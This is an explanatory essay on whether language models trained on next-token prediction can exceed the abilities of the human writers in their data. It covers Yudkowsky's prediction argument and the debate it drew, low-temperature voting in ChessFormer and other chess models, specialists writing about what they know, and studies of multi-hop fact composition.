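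Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of every text on the internet. He argued that this task can require more intelligence than the smartest of the writers had, and gave several kinds of text as examples.

### Answers that come before the working

Yudkowsky imagines a list on the internet in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. A person can easily produce such a line by multiplying 89 and 97 and writing "8633, 89, 97". A model that reads from left to right gets 8633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. This takes a little trial and error for small primes, but nobody knows a practical way to do it on ordinary computers when the primes are hundreds of digits long. The writer doesn't face this problem because they start with the primes.

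Hashes can also make a page harder to predict than to write. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters. Computing the string takes a fraction of a second, but cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can work back from the string to an unknown text. If a page gives the hash before the text, a model can't use the hash to predict the text without breaking the function.

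These examples don't contradict Zhang and colleagues' proof, because the teachers' score in that proof is based on the answers in the data. Every answer in the list of primes is right, so the teachers score 100%, even if none of them could factor the large numbers when asked. A model that imitated them perfectly would only equal that score, but to do so it would have to factor numbers that no person can.

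Tom Shlomi, in a comment on the post, pointed out that ordinary text also often gives an outcome before the events that led to it. Some chess records, for example, list the winner before the moves. Shlomi argued that if a good enough predictor learned from such records, a prompt with White listed as the winner could produce superhuman play. He was replying to the commenter titotal, who expected a model trained on human games to mostly model the psychology of players such as Magnus Carlsen and to lose badly to Stockfish, a chess program built to win.

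Shlomi's method should help, but perhaps not very much. By Bayes' rule, learning that White wins multiplies the probability of each White move by

P(White wins | move) / P(White wins)

Suppose White wins half of the games from some position, and 60% of those in which White plays a certain move. Prompting a language model for a game that White won then makes that move only 1.2 times as likely. The prompt also makes blunders by Black more likely, since they are another way for White to win.

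### Text that records events

Writers also report things they could not have foreseen. Scientists describe how an experiment came out in the results section of a paper, and journalists report what happened on a particular day. These writers only had to find out what happened, but a model that gave their reports a high probability would have had to predict it. Yudkowsky cites a remark by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that text is a shadow of the processes that caused it, and that learning to predict the text means learning to predict those processes.

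People were still using the argument in 2026. A LessWrong post of 19 May, *Implications Of Predicting The Next Token*, links to Yudkowsky's post. Daniel Reeves (2026) restated the argument in *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, with an example he credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In the example, doctors write case histories of patients with a new disease they don't understand. One doctor records that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. A simple model might predict the fever because coughs and fevers often appear together in text. Reeves argues that to keep improving, a model would eventually need something like a theory of the disease, from which it could predict how patients will fare and which medicines will help.

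Reeves concludes that there is no clear ceiling on how intelligent such a model could become, though he says he isn't claiming models are already smarter than people. His example is more convincing than a single news story because the same disease shapes thousands of case histories, and a model can compare them. But the model's predictions still depend on what the doctors recorded. If the fever depends on a gene that nobody tested for, the histories may not contain enough information to predict it.

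### Errors and edited text

Predicting a mistake can take more knowledge than making it. A pupil who thinks 1/2 + 1/3 is 2/5 only has to add the numerators and the denominators, but someone predicting that answer has to know how this pupil goes wrong. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays a person so well that she makes the same mistakes, though she need not be as error-prone herself.

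Writers can also spend hours on a passage that a model must predict one token at a time. The model makes one pass through its layers for each token, which Yudkowsky guessed might amount to 200 steps in GPT-4. His example is a rap battle that took someone an hour to write. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that people can also improvise raps. That is true, but some text could not have been improvised, such as a poem whose first line prepares for its last.

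Yudkowsky's most extreme example is a person making up nonsense words. The speaker can say any word, but a predictor that gave the actual next word a 20% chance would need extraordinary insight into that person. Kulveit found this example misleading because a mind that could do this would be so far beyond any real system that we learn nothing about GPT by imagining it. Kulveit added that a model with limited resources would be unlikely to use them on such a task.

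He made a similar point about mistakes. Random slips are nearly impossible to predict, and the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to reproduce the process that caused it. In the fractions example, a model could learn to add the numerators together and the denominators together whenever the text looks like this pupil's work. That takes no more mathematical ability than the pupil has, although the model still has to recognise when to do it.

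### What the argument establishes

Kulveit agreed that predicting text does not limit a model to human intelligence, but he objected to the post's claim that it is "naked mathematical truth" that GPT's training task is harder than being a human. He argued that human brains also make predictions, about what the senses will receive next. Astral Codex Ten describes the neuroscientific theory behind this, predictive coding, in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts its connections to predict better. Doing this perfectly would be as hard as predicting text perfectly, because the senses can receive almost anything. For example, a friend of Kulveit's worked on the data that led to the discovery of the Higgs boson, which involved predicting the combined results of huge numbers of particle collisions. Comparing the two tasks makes sense only if one specifies how well each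 must be done.

Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the narrower claim that being a human is not enough to solve GPT's task. His post responded to the claim that a model trained to imitate text can't become smarter than the text. Kulveit agreed that this claim is wrong but still considered the reasoning in that sentence invalid.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether the difficulty of a task means much when models are far from doing it perfectly. He imagined a game of rock, paper, scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in some sense is much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player can easily win a third of the time by ignoring the encrypted message. Similarly, a commenter on LessWrong offered readers a million dollars to prove within five minutes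 that P ≠ NP, an unproved conjecture in computer science, and doubted that the offer had made anyone smarter.

Another commenter later argued that Kulveit had focused on the minimum of the loss when the argument was about its slope. The minimum reveals little about what a particular system can achieve, whereas the slope at human level shows whether a model already as able as a person would still lower its loss by becoming more able. Yudkowsky's examples show that it would. Someone else took the disputed sentence to mean only that the task leaves room to do better than a human, as chess and computing the digits of pi also do. Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant this.

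The argument is sound when read this way, and it refutes the idea that prediction stops rewarding ability at the writers' level. But training can reward an ability without producing it. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, a 2024 study, describes a small planning task that two kinds of network failed completely, even though the test problems were like those in training. During training, a model sees the correct earlier steps of each answer. The study found that a model can use these steps to fit the training data without learning to plan, and then fails when it must produce the whole answer itself.

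It also doesn't follow that a model thinks differently from a human. Yudkowsky wrote that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking like humans, since their task is different and harder. A reviewer of the post called this a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim but defending only a modest one. Yudkowsky claims in the title that GPTs are predictors, but he shows only that their developers train them to predict. The reviewer added that a different way of thinking would depend mainly on whether the task is different, and less on whether it is harder. Christiano, like Yudkowsky, expects models to think very differently from people. Kulveit thinks limits on computation could push a model either towards human methods or away from them.

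A model may also have ability that its writing doesn't show, like the actress who plays a less able character. In *Goal oriented cognition in “a single forward pass”*, LessWrong users dxu and habryka discussed whether a model would reach human-level intelligence internally before its output matched human writing. habryka strongly expected the model to develop many vastly superhuman capabilities, such as memory for facts, next-token prediction and speed at writing code. But habryka also argued that people learn to avoid lines of thought that lead them astray, while something that throws a model off course will do so every time. So a model could know far more than any person but reason less reliably over a long task.

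### How much the loss rewards foresight

The argument shows that training rewards superhuman prediction, but not by how much. For example, a model with an average loss of 2.4 bits per token, slightly better than Chinchilla's 2.8 or so, would have a total loss of 24,000 bits on a 10,000-token scientific paper. If the paper reports whether a drug worked, and the model assigns each answer a 50% probability, it loses one bit when the paper first reveals the answer. A model that could foresee the result would avoid that bit of loss, reducing the total by about 0.004%.

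One bit is also the most that such foresight can save on average. If the answer is already fairly predictable, a calibrated model loses less than a bit on average, even though it loses more when the answer is a surprise. Most papers also state the main result in the abstract, so the model has already seen it by the results section. Foreseeing the measurements could save more. If every first digit were equally likely in advance, foreseeing the first digits of 30 measurements would save about 100 bits, or 0.4% of the loss on the paper.

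A model can usually reduce its loss more by improving its other predictions. Under the re-estimated scaling law, Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 2,300 bits over 10,000 tokens. If a model's size limits how much it can learn, it may do better to use its parameters to predict technical terms and the usual wording of a methods section than to predict whether the drug works.

This gives the soft ceiling some support, but a small reward doesn't by itself stop a model from learning. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, Ward A, noted that the loss weighs every token equally, while people care about very few of them. In "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of", a person testing a model would check only whether it names Kenya next, but the model gets just as much credit for predicting "capital" after "the". Answers to difficult exam questions also make up a tiny share of all text, but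 GPT-4 still learned to answer many of those questions.

The argument for a soft ceiling therefore needs a reason why the reward would shrink near human level in particular. One possible reason is that writers use their own abilities in nearly everything they write. Understanding an argument as well as its author helps to predict every step of it, while an ability that no writer has helps mainly where facts outside the writer's control determined what came next. For some abilities, that could still be a lot of text. A good theory of Reeves's disease would slightly lower the loss on every case history of the disease, and on many others if the theory also applied to related diseases.

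### Abilities that training cannot find step by step

Even a large reward may have no effect if a model has to acquire the whole ability at once. Training uses gradient descent, which adjusts the model in small steps to reduce the loss, so it can build up an ability gradually if a crude version helps. In Reeves's example, a model that has learned that fevers are slightly more common among bat farmers predicts a little better, and each refinement helps a little more.

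Breaking a hash is different because changing a single letter of the text changes the hash beyond recognition, so a method that is almost right does no better than guessing. A model that could break hashes would eliminate nearly all its loss on the text after each hash, but no small change to the parameters lowers that loss, so training has no gradient to follow. Factoring the products of large primes probably poses the same problem, and Yudkowsky himself said that GPT obviously wouldn't learn to do it.

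Commenters on LessWrong debated whether tiny improvements in prediction could still guide training. A model might guess the upcoming text, compute its hash and predict the hash's characters. One commenter argued that raising the chance of a correct guess from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰ would be some benefit, at least in principle. Another replied that training would eliminate this strategy, because giving each of the 64 possible characters a probability of 1/64 works far better.

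The second commenter also argued that this training would leave a model worse than a human at producing a matching hash and text, even though it would reward an ability that no human has. A person can easily produce a matching pair by choosing the text first and then computing its hash. A model might have enough computing power to do the same internally, but training would discourage it because the hash it computed would almost never match the one in the training text. The model would instead learn to write random characters followed by an unrelated text.

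Yudkowsky contrasted this with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces examples and a second program tries to distinguish them from real ones. The generator could fool the second program with any matching pair. He concluded that GPTs have a much harder training task than such networks. Christiano replied that the generator's task is even harder than next-token prediction if it must convincingly continue a text it is given.

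### Circumstances that the text leaves out

Prediction can be harder than writing partly because the predictor lacks information that no amount of ability can recover. A writer knows what they want to say, whom they are addressing and what is happening around them, and may put little of this into words. Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, uses a simple model to show how this affects a predictor that has learned everything text can teach. A companion paper from the same month argues that next-token prediction is useful only when the text includes enough about the circumstances behind it.

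Every token in Corielli's model is 0 or 1. A hidden condition determines whether the tokens strictly alternate or come from tosses of a fair coin. Suppose the text so far is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, and let π be the probability, given this text, that the next token follows the alternating rule. The best possible prediction gives the next alternating token, 0, a probability of

π + (1 − π)/2 = (1 + π)/2

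If π is 80%, the predictor is 90% sure of a 0. When the next token is a coin toss, it should be 50% sure. The predictor has made no mistake, but its uncertainty is 0.47 bits instead of 1 bit. Corielli calls the difference, here 0.53 bits, a sufficiency gap. Neither more training on the same kind of text nor a change of temperature can close it.

Outside information can narrow the gap. Suppose a document, a measurement or a human checker indicates which condition holds and is right with probability γ. If it indicates a coin toss, the predictor should consider a coin toss more likely than alternation only if γ is greater than π. With γ at 90%, the probability of alternation falls from 80% to about 31%, and the predictor's confidence in a 0 from 90% to about 65%. The gap closes fully only if the information is always right. The predictor must also have learned how to use such information, which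 Corielli treats as a separate requirement.

The predictor is overconfident only when the next token is a coin toss. In the 80% of these cases where the alternating rule applies, it is less sure than it could be. Its probabilities are right on average. The gap supports a version of the information ceiling. But like Majumdar's reliability ceiling, it gives no reason to expect a limit at human level, because a person who saw only the same digits could do no better.

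It does narrow Yudkowsky's argument, though. A more able predictor can lower its loss by working out the factors of 8633, because they follow from the number. Nothing in the text determines the next coin toss, so it adds one bit of irreducible loss. Nonsense words are probably close to the coin toss, while news stories and experimental results fall in between. Greater ability lowers the loss only on what the preceding text, together with everything learned in training, makes predictable.

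*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) proves related limits on how much of an utterance's meaning anyone can recover from its words alone. Experiments on models with up to 14 billion parameters, including some trained on images as well as text, agreed with the theory. The theorems concern an utterance without its context, but people also use context to work out what someone means. A long document supplies some of that context, and the study leaves open how much it would help.

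## Averaging out the writers' mistakes

People who get a question wrong often get it wrong in different ways. If more people give the right answer than any single wrong one, a model can beat them all by giving the most common answer. Lowering the temperature makes a model do this, but it makes the model less accurate when so many people share a mistake that it is more common than the right answer.

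### Temperature as a vote

Suppose two writers each answer a certain kind of question correctly 40% of the time. Each writer always makes the same mistake when wrong, but the two writers' mistakes differ. If each wrote half of the training text, a perfect copy sampled at temperature 1 gives the right answer 40% of the time and each wrong answer 30% of the time. It does exactly as well as the writers, which is consistent with the proof about perfect copies.

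A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to sum to 1, so T = 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling. The right answer's 0.4 becomes 0.16 and each wrong answer's 0.3 becomes 0.09, so the model is right 0.16/0.34 of the time, or 47%. It is right about 90% of the time at T = 0.1, and almost always when T is near zero.

A model that copied only one of these writers would get worse at low temperatures. Each writer makes their usual mistake 60% of the time, so the model would end up always making it. The right answer is the most likely one only when the model learns from both writers.

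Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the experts, although the winning answer only needs more votes than any other. They prove that a model beats its best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always giving the most likely answer would beat that expert. A model can outperform even a single expert this way if the expert's errors are random. Someone who knows the answer to a ten-option question, but picks an option at random half the time, is right 55% of the time and chooses each wrong option 5% of the time. A model that copied this person at a low temperature would almost always be right.

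The vote fails when the most common answer is a mistake. Suppose 45% of writers share one mistake, 35% are right and 20% make a different mistake. The table shows how often a perfect copy is right in this case and in the earlier one.

| Temperature | 40% right, 30% and 30% wrong | 35% right, 45% and 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 7% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

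Whether a low temperature helps overall depends on the mix of questions. On a test with equal numbers of these two kinds, the score would rise from 37.5% at temperature 1 to 50% near zero. But when only a few writers know the right answer, say one in ten, and most of the others agree on a wrong one, a model near temperature zero would almost never give the right answer.

Voting is less direct when answers are long, because the program applies the temperature to one token at a time. Writers who agree on an answer may split their vote by starting it with different words, which lets a smaller group that shares a wording win. A program can reduce this problem by sampling many complete answers and choosing the most common one.

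### ChessFormer

Chess is a convenient test because its moves are short and easy to score. Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters, which they called ChessFormer, on games from the website Lichess played between January and October 2023. Lichess gives each player a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500.

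The models received each game as text, one character at a time, with the moves and the result but no ratings. They weren't given the rules or a picture of the board. To measure a model's strength, the researchers had it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. They had estimated the Lichess ratings of these levels as 1552, 1842 and 2142. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

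At temperature 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a level of around 1500, though the researchers elsewhere put the first at about 1450. Under the standard Elo formula, a player who leads an opponent by d points can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a lead of 450 points, the first model could expect to score about 93% against the best players it had learned from. The models rose above their caps only at low temperatures.

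The comparison slightly favours the models, because people also lose games by running out of time. But that advantage is the same at every temperature, so it can't explain why lowering the temperature helped.

The result is less impressive when compared with all Lichess players. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) gives the average Lichess rating as 1525 and says that 5% of players are below 1000. The first model therefore learned from some of the weakest players on the site and came close to the average rating.

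### Where the improvement came from

A weak player may play reasonably for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, a vote should help most in positions where a blunder could lose the game. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 100 games between the model capped at 1000, playing at temperature 0.001, and the weakest Stockfish level. At each of the model's turns, they drew 100 moves from it at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to compare them with the move the model had played.

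The low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning, averaged over positions, from 37.80% to 39.95%. The gain was much larger in a few positions, in some cases above 5 percentage points. The model also chose Stockfish's top move 30% of the time, up from 23%.

This pattern makes sense because many positions offer several moves of similar value, and it hardly matters which one the vote selects. In one of the researchers' examples, by contrast, Black loses a lot of material unless its rook moves to a particular square. As the temperature falls, the model puts more probability on that move. Even the average gain of about 2 points matters over a whole game, because the model made about 38 moves per game.

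### Why the 1500 model did not surpass its data

The model capped at 1500 did not play above 1500 at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its teachers' moves were not varied enough. On their account, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, so removing the errors leaves play at the 1500 level. The same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000, because the weaker player may not know things that the stronger one does.

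To measure variety, they took positions that occurred at least 100 times in a sample of a million games, calculated the entropy of the moves people chose, and divided it by the logarithm of the number of legal moves. The result is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if people choose every legal move equally often. The average fell as the cap rose from 1000 to 1300 and again from 1300 to 1500, as their explanation predicts.

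This is weak support because few positions from the middle of a game recur 100 times, so the measurement mainly covers openings and some endgames. Entropy also doesn't show whether mistakes cancel out. If only three moves were legal, the two cases in the table above would score 0.99 and 0.95, even though voting is always right in one and always wrong in the other.

All three models reached about 1500 at best, and a simpler possible explanation is that a network of this size can't get any further by training on the text of the moves, whoever played them. Training larger networks on the same games would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

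### A hundred writers who each know a fifth of the facts

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on facts instead of chess moves. The team included three of the ChessFormer researchers, so the study extends their earlier work and is not an independent replication. The team built a large network of facts about invented people and places so that the model, a version of GPT-2, could not have learned the answers earlier.

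They then simulated writers who each had a 20% chance of knowing any given fact. When a writer didn't know a fact, the program substituted a false version of the same kind, for example replacing one country with another. The writers produced 10 million short paragraphs. The model trained on these, then completed sentences about the facts. With 100 writers, it completed over 80% of the sentences correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single writer.

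The improvement is so large because the writers' errors are spread over many different wrong answers. About 20 of the 100 writers answer a typical question correctly. If the other 80 are spread over 40 wrong answers, each wrong answer gets about two votes. With only five writers, one would typically be right and the other four might each give a different wrong answer, producing a tie. Adding writers therefore helps even if none of them knows more than the rest.

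The simulated writers made their mistakes independently, which is the best possible case for a vote. Abreu and colleagues point out that people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it. The researchers also studied writers who mostly write about what they know, a setting where a model can do well without relying on independent errors.

Evidence from ordinary language is weaker. Zhang and colleagues tested several language models, with 163 million to 7 billion parameters, on reading questions about Wikipedia passages, and found that lower temperatures improved the scores. But they compared each model with itself at other temperatures, not with the people who wrote its training text. The test therefore shows that a low temperature can help with language, but not that it made a model better than those writers.

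### Other models of human chess

An earlier set of models showed a similar effect. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia to predict human moves, not to win. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million Lichess games between players in a narrow rating range. The lowest range was 1100 to 1199, and the highest started at 1900. Maia always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability, which is equivalent to a temperature of zero.

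According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the version trained on the lowest range had a rating of 1487 in Lichess blitz, a fast form of the game. The versions also tended to predict most accurately the moves of players slightly stronger than those they learned from. For example, the version trained on the lowest range was most accurate for players rated 1200 to 1299. We would expect both results if choosing the most likely move removes some of the players' mistakes.

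Choosing the most likely move helps less at expert level. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024; a different Zhang and a different team) describes Allie, a model with 355 million parameters trained on 91 million human games. Each training game began with the players' ratings, so the researchers could prompt the model to play at a given strength.

Allie performed at 2260 against players rated 2500 when it was prompted for a rating of 2500 and always chose the most likely move. A version that sampled moves at temperature 1 and was prompted with the opponent's rating performed at 2136. Choosing the most likely move therefore added at most about 120 points, and the model still performed 240 points below the rating in the prompt.

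The Allie team closed this gap by adding search, in which a program tries out continuations before choosing a move. Allie reached 2528 with an average of about 50 simulated continuations per move, and more in positions where a person would think for longer. It judged the resulting positions using estimates also learned only from human games. This suggests that the gap came less from mistakes in the experts' games than from calculations the model could not do in one step.

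### A teacher that makes few mistakes

If voting works by removing errors, a student should improve little on a teacher that makes few of them. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers to imitate Stockfish, which plays chess far better than any human. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in the positions from 10 million human games, estimating the chance of winning after that move. The transformers learned to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates without search, then played the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

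The largest student, with 270 million parameters, played well but was clearly weaker than its teacher, Stockfish. In a tournament among programs, the student was rated 2299, and Stockfish was rated 2711 with the same time limit as in training. Under the Elo formula, the student would score about 9% against Stockfish. Ratings from games against other programs on Lichess were almost the same, at 2299 and 2713.

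Later work often quotes a higher rating for the student, such as the 2895 in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). That is above the teacher's 2713, but the student earned it against people, while the teacher earned its rating against programs. Ruoss and colleagues warn that these two groups of opponents rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. The higher rating shows that the student played at grandmaster level against people, but not that it was stronger than Stockfish.

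The main obstacle seems to have been the student's own errors. In experiments with smaller students, the researchers gave Stockfish up to ten times as long to produce the training estimates, but the students showed no consistent improvement, solving between 83% and 85% of a set of chess puzzles. In one game, the largest student strongly disagreed with Stockfish about a move, and the chess masters who analysed it concluded that Stockfish was right. Ruoss and colleagues think this kind of training is unlikely to make a student much better than its teacher.

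They also trained students to copy only the move that Stockfish considered best. With equal numbers of training examples, these students were rated about 250 points below those that learned its estimates. The researchers suspect this is because a single chosen move carries less information. It doesn't show whether the second-best move was nearly as good or much worse. They expect most of the gap would disappear if the student learned how strongly the teacher favoured each move.

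Most human writing is more like the single chosen move, since people seldom record how good they thought the alternatives were. But when many people face the same choice, how often they give each answer provides some of the missing information and also makes voting possible.

### The limit of voting

Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors gives no evidence that a model could produce solutions a human expert couldn't devise, and that they have not shown any new abstract reasoning. A vote that only chooses among answers people already give also can't meet Cunningham's benchmark of beating the best individual on each question. ChessFormer could outplay everyone it learned from using moves that many of those players might have found, because it found them more consistently over a whole game.

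## Combining what no single writer knew

In a vote, an expert's answer counts no more than anyone else's. But people write mostly about what they know, so a model that imitates the people who usually write about each topic can outscore every one of them across topics, even at temperature 1. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection and distinguish it from skill generalisation, in which a model combines facts from different writers to reach an answer that none of them had.

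### Answering as a specialist would

Cunningham imagines a program that learns to recognise tumours from scans that several radiologists have labelled. If a children's radiologist labels the scans of children and a veterinary radiologist labels those of animals, the program could do better across all the scans than either radiologist. Nobody has to specify which radiologist the program should copy, because the right specialist has labelled each kind of scan.

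Much depends on who writes what. Take a chemist and a historian who are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 70%. If each wrote half of the text in both fields, a perfect copy at temperature 1 would also score 70%. But if the chemist wrote 90% of the chemistry and the historian 90% of the history, the copy's score in each field would be

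0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%

The copy beats both people overall, though it is slightly worse than the chemist at chemistry. As proved earlier, it can't beat whichever writer is better on a given question.

Abreu and colleagues give a condition that must hold for a perfect copy of two writers, a and b, to beat both. Write r_a(x) for a's expected score on question x and g(a|x) for the share of the answers to x that a wrote, and likewise for b. Their Theorem 2.1 says that, averaged over the test questions,

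(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x)) > 0

The product is positive wherever the better writer also wrote more. For the chemist and the historian, it is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 in both fields.

The proof compares the copy with each writer in turn. The copy beats a only if g(b|x)(r_b(x) − r_a(x)) is positive on average, that is, if it gains more from b's answers than it loses. It beats b only if g(a|x)(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) is positive on average. Adding the two expressions gives the theorem. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the sum can be positive on average even when one of the expressions is negative on average. If the chemist knew more than the historian about everything and wrote most of the text, the condition would hold, but the copy would do worse than the chemist because it would sometimes answer like the historian.

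Abreu and colleagues tested selection on the same invented network of about 54,500 facts that they had used to study voting. They divided the facts into 5,000 subjects and gave each simulated writer a level of accuracy on each subject. In one version every writer knew 1% of all the facts, and in another 10%. A setting α controlled how closely the writers kept to what they knew. When a fact came up, a writer with accuracy s on that subject stated it with probability

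αs + (1 − α)

At α = 1, people who knew nothing about a subject never wrote about it. At α = 0.8, the lowest value tested, they stated a fifth of the facts that came up. With enough writers, the model could complete nearly all the facts correctly, even when each writer knew only 1% of them. Its accuracy rose with α.

Selection may not fully explain the result. The writers' false statements were random, as in the voting experiment, so a vote could also have helped. Suppose one writer in 100 knew a subject completely and the other 99 knew nothing about it. At α = 0.8, only about 5% of the statements on that subject would be true, and a model could identify them only because the false ones disagreed with each other. The experiment also left out shared misconceptions, which cause a vote to fail.

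Selection works against a model when the people who write most about a subject know least about it. In the example above, the copy scores lower than the two specialists if they write less than half of the text in their own fields. If they write 30% of it, the copy scores 62%. Cunningham suggests that conspiracy theories and pseudoscience may be real examples of this. Astrologers write much of the text about astrology, and when he asked GPT-4 in 2023 what Virgos are like, it listed their supposed traits as facts. Fine-tuning on answers by paid writers who aren't experts improves most test scores, but he suggests it could also teach a model to answer like those writers and make less use of specialist knowledge.

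### A question that neither person can answer

In Cunningham's linear model, an answer is a weighted sum of features that are each +1 or −1. The model shows how a reader can know more than any single writer. Suppose a machine has three switches and a dial. The question (1, −1, 1) is what the dial shows when the first and third switches are up and the second is down. The switches' true weights are 5, 2 and 1, but nobody knows them.

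Dora has seen the dial show 8 with every switch up and 4 with only the second switch down. Moving that switch down replaces +w₂ with −w₂, so the drop of 4 is twice the second weight, and the second weight is 2. The other two weights must add up to 6, but she can't tell how much each contributes. In Cunningham's model, people start with the same expectations about every weight, so she guesses 3 for each. Emil has also seen 8 with every switch up, and 6 with only the third switch down. He works out that the third weight is 1 and guesses 3.5 for each of the others.

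Neither Dora nor Emil has seen (1, −1, −1). Dora's weights give 3 − 2 − 3 = −2, and Emil's give 3.5 − 3.5 − 1 = −1. Someone who reads both records knows that the second weight is 2 and the third is 1, so the first must be 8 − 2 − 1 = 5. The correct answer is 5 − 2 − 1 = 2.

| Switches | True answer | Dora | Emil | Reader of both records | Average of Dora and Emil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
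| (1, −1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| (1, −1, −1) | 2 | −2 | −1 | 2 | −1.5 |

Neither voting nor selection could produce the answer to the last question, because both people are wrong and their average is wrong too.

The result depends on Dora and Emil recording only what they saw. Cunningham conjectures that if they also wrote down guesses for every other combination, a computer would learn the average of their weights and give the answers in the last column. It would then do worse than Dora on the combination only she had seen, and worse than Emil on the one only he had seen.

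The example is also easy because the reader already knows that the effects of the switches add up. If two switches interacted, the three readings might not determine the fourth. Cunningham had trouble finding clear cases with real language models. A model might translate between two languages that no one person speaks, but he knew of no explicit confirmation of this. He also cites a study by Armengol-Estapé and two co-authors in which GPT-3 answered questions in Catalan fairly well, although Catalan made up only about 0.02% of its training text. He infers that GPT-3 could answer questions in Catalan that no Catalan speaker could. This is plausible but would be hard to verify for any particular question.

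### Joining two facts

Abreu and colleagues tested this kind of combination with two-step questions, such as which award the screenwriter of an invented film received. Answering requires knowing who wrote the film and which award that person received. Each simulated writer knew only one subject and made no mistakes. The training text contained paragraphs of single facts and up to 80,000 two-step facts that one writer could have worked out alone. The test questions combined facts from different subjects, so no single writer could have answered them.

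A version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters answered 34% of these questions correctly. A model could get 20% using shortcuts such as naming the most common answer of the right kind. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples in training. Varying the wording of the single facts raised it to 37%, but doing the same for the two-step examples made no difference.

When the model learned to write down the screenwriter's name as an intermediate step, its accuracy rose to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues note that this turns the task into selection, since some writer knew the answer to each step. Whether the task is called selection matters little for the imitation ceiling, because the model still reached a final answer that no writer could have given.

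The researchers expected the model to learn to combine facts because this can be simpler than memorising. A model can fit the two-step examples by storing each answer separately, or by storing the single facts and learning one rule for chaining them. The researchers show that a learner that always finds the simplest solution will use the rule once the two-step answers would take more space to store than the single facts and the rule together. With 80,000 examples and about 54,500 facts, that should already have happened unless the rule took as much space as some 25,000 facts. Yet the model got about two thirds of the test questions wrong, so the argument leaves out something about how networks learn.

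Later studies suggest that the 34% may also depend on which people and places appeared in the two-step examples. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The training text also included two-step facts about some of these people, such as the birthday of someone's friend. The best version of GPT-2 correctly answered 76% of new two-step questions about people in that group. For people who appeared only in single facts, it answered about 1% correctly, although it recalled 82% of the single facts about them. The models seem to have learned something about particular people instead of a general rule.

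Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found a similar failure when no two-step training example included the person or thing linking the two facts. They then designed networks that pass the linking name explicitly from one round of computation to the next. Two of the three designs answered almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answers. When they were trained to predict every token, as language models are, their accuracy rose and then fell.

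In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned larger models, including GPT-4o, on facts such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay's birthplace is Showing", then asked for the birthplace of Russ's spouse. The models did well when they could write out the steps, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately, even though they had learned both facts. They could sometimes answer immediately if the two facts had appeared in the same training document.

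Llama 3 had some success in another test, where Balesni and colleagues taught it only one new fact, such as an invented person's favourite programming language, and relied on pretraining for the other, such as who created the language. It answered about 20% of the two-step questions correctly without writing anything out. It knew the second fact only about 65% of the time, so it would have scored well below 100% even if it had combined the facts perfectly. Nobody has fully explained why models can sometimes combine a new fact with one from pretraining but fail with two new facts. Putting the facts in the prompt doesn't guarantee success either. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), transformers with 8 billion parameters answered a simple two-step question about birth years correctly only about half the time, compared with a third for guessing.

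Chatbots routinely write out the steps, which removes much of this obstacle. But a model answering these test questions doesn't have to work out which facts to join, because the phrase "Russ's spouse" points to the first one. If a chemist and a historian have each published half of an answer and no one has seen the connection, a model would have to find it without such a clue. Balesni and colleagues observe that models combine facts more easily when people have already put them in the same document, but those are the combinations human readers are least likely to have missed.

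### Clues scattered over many documents

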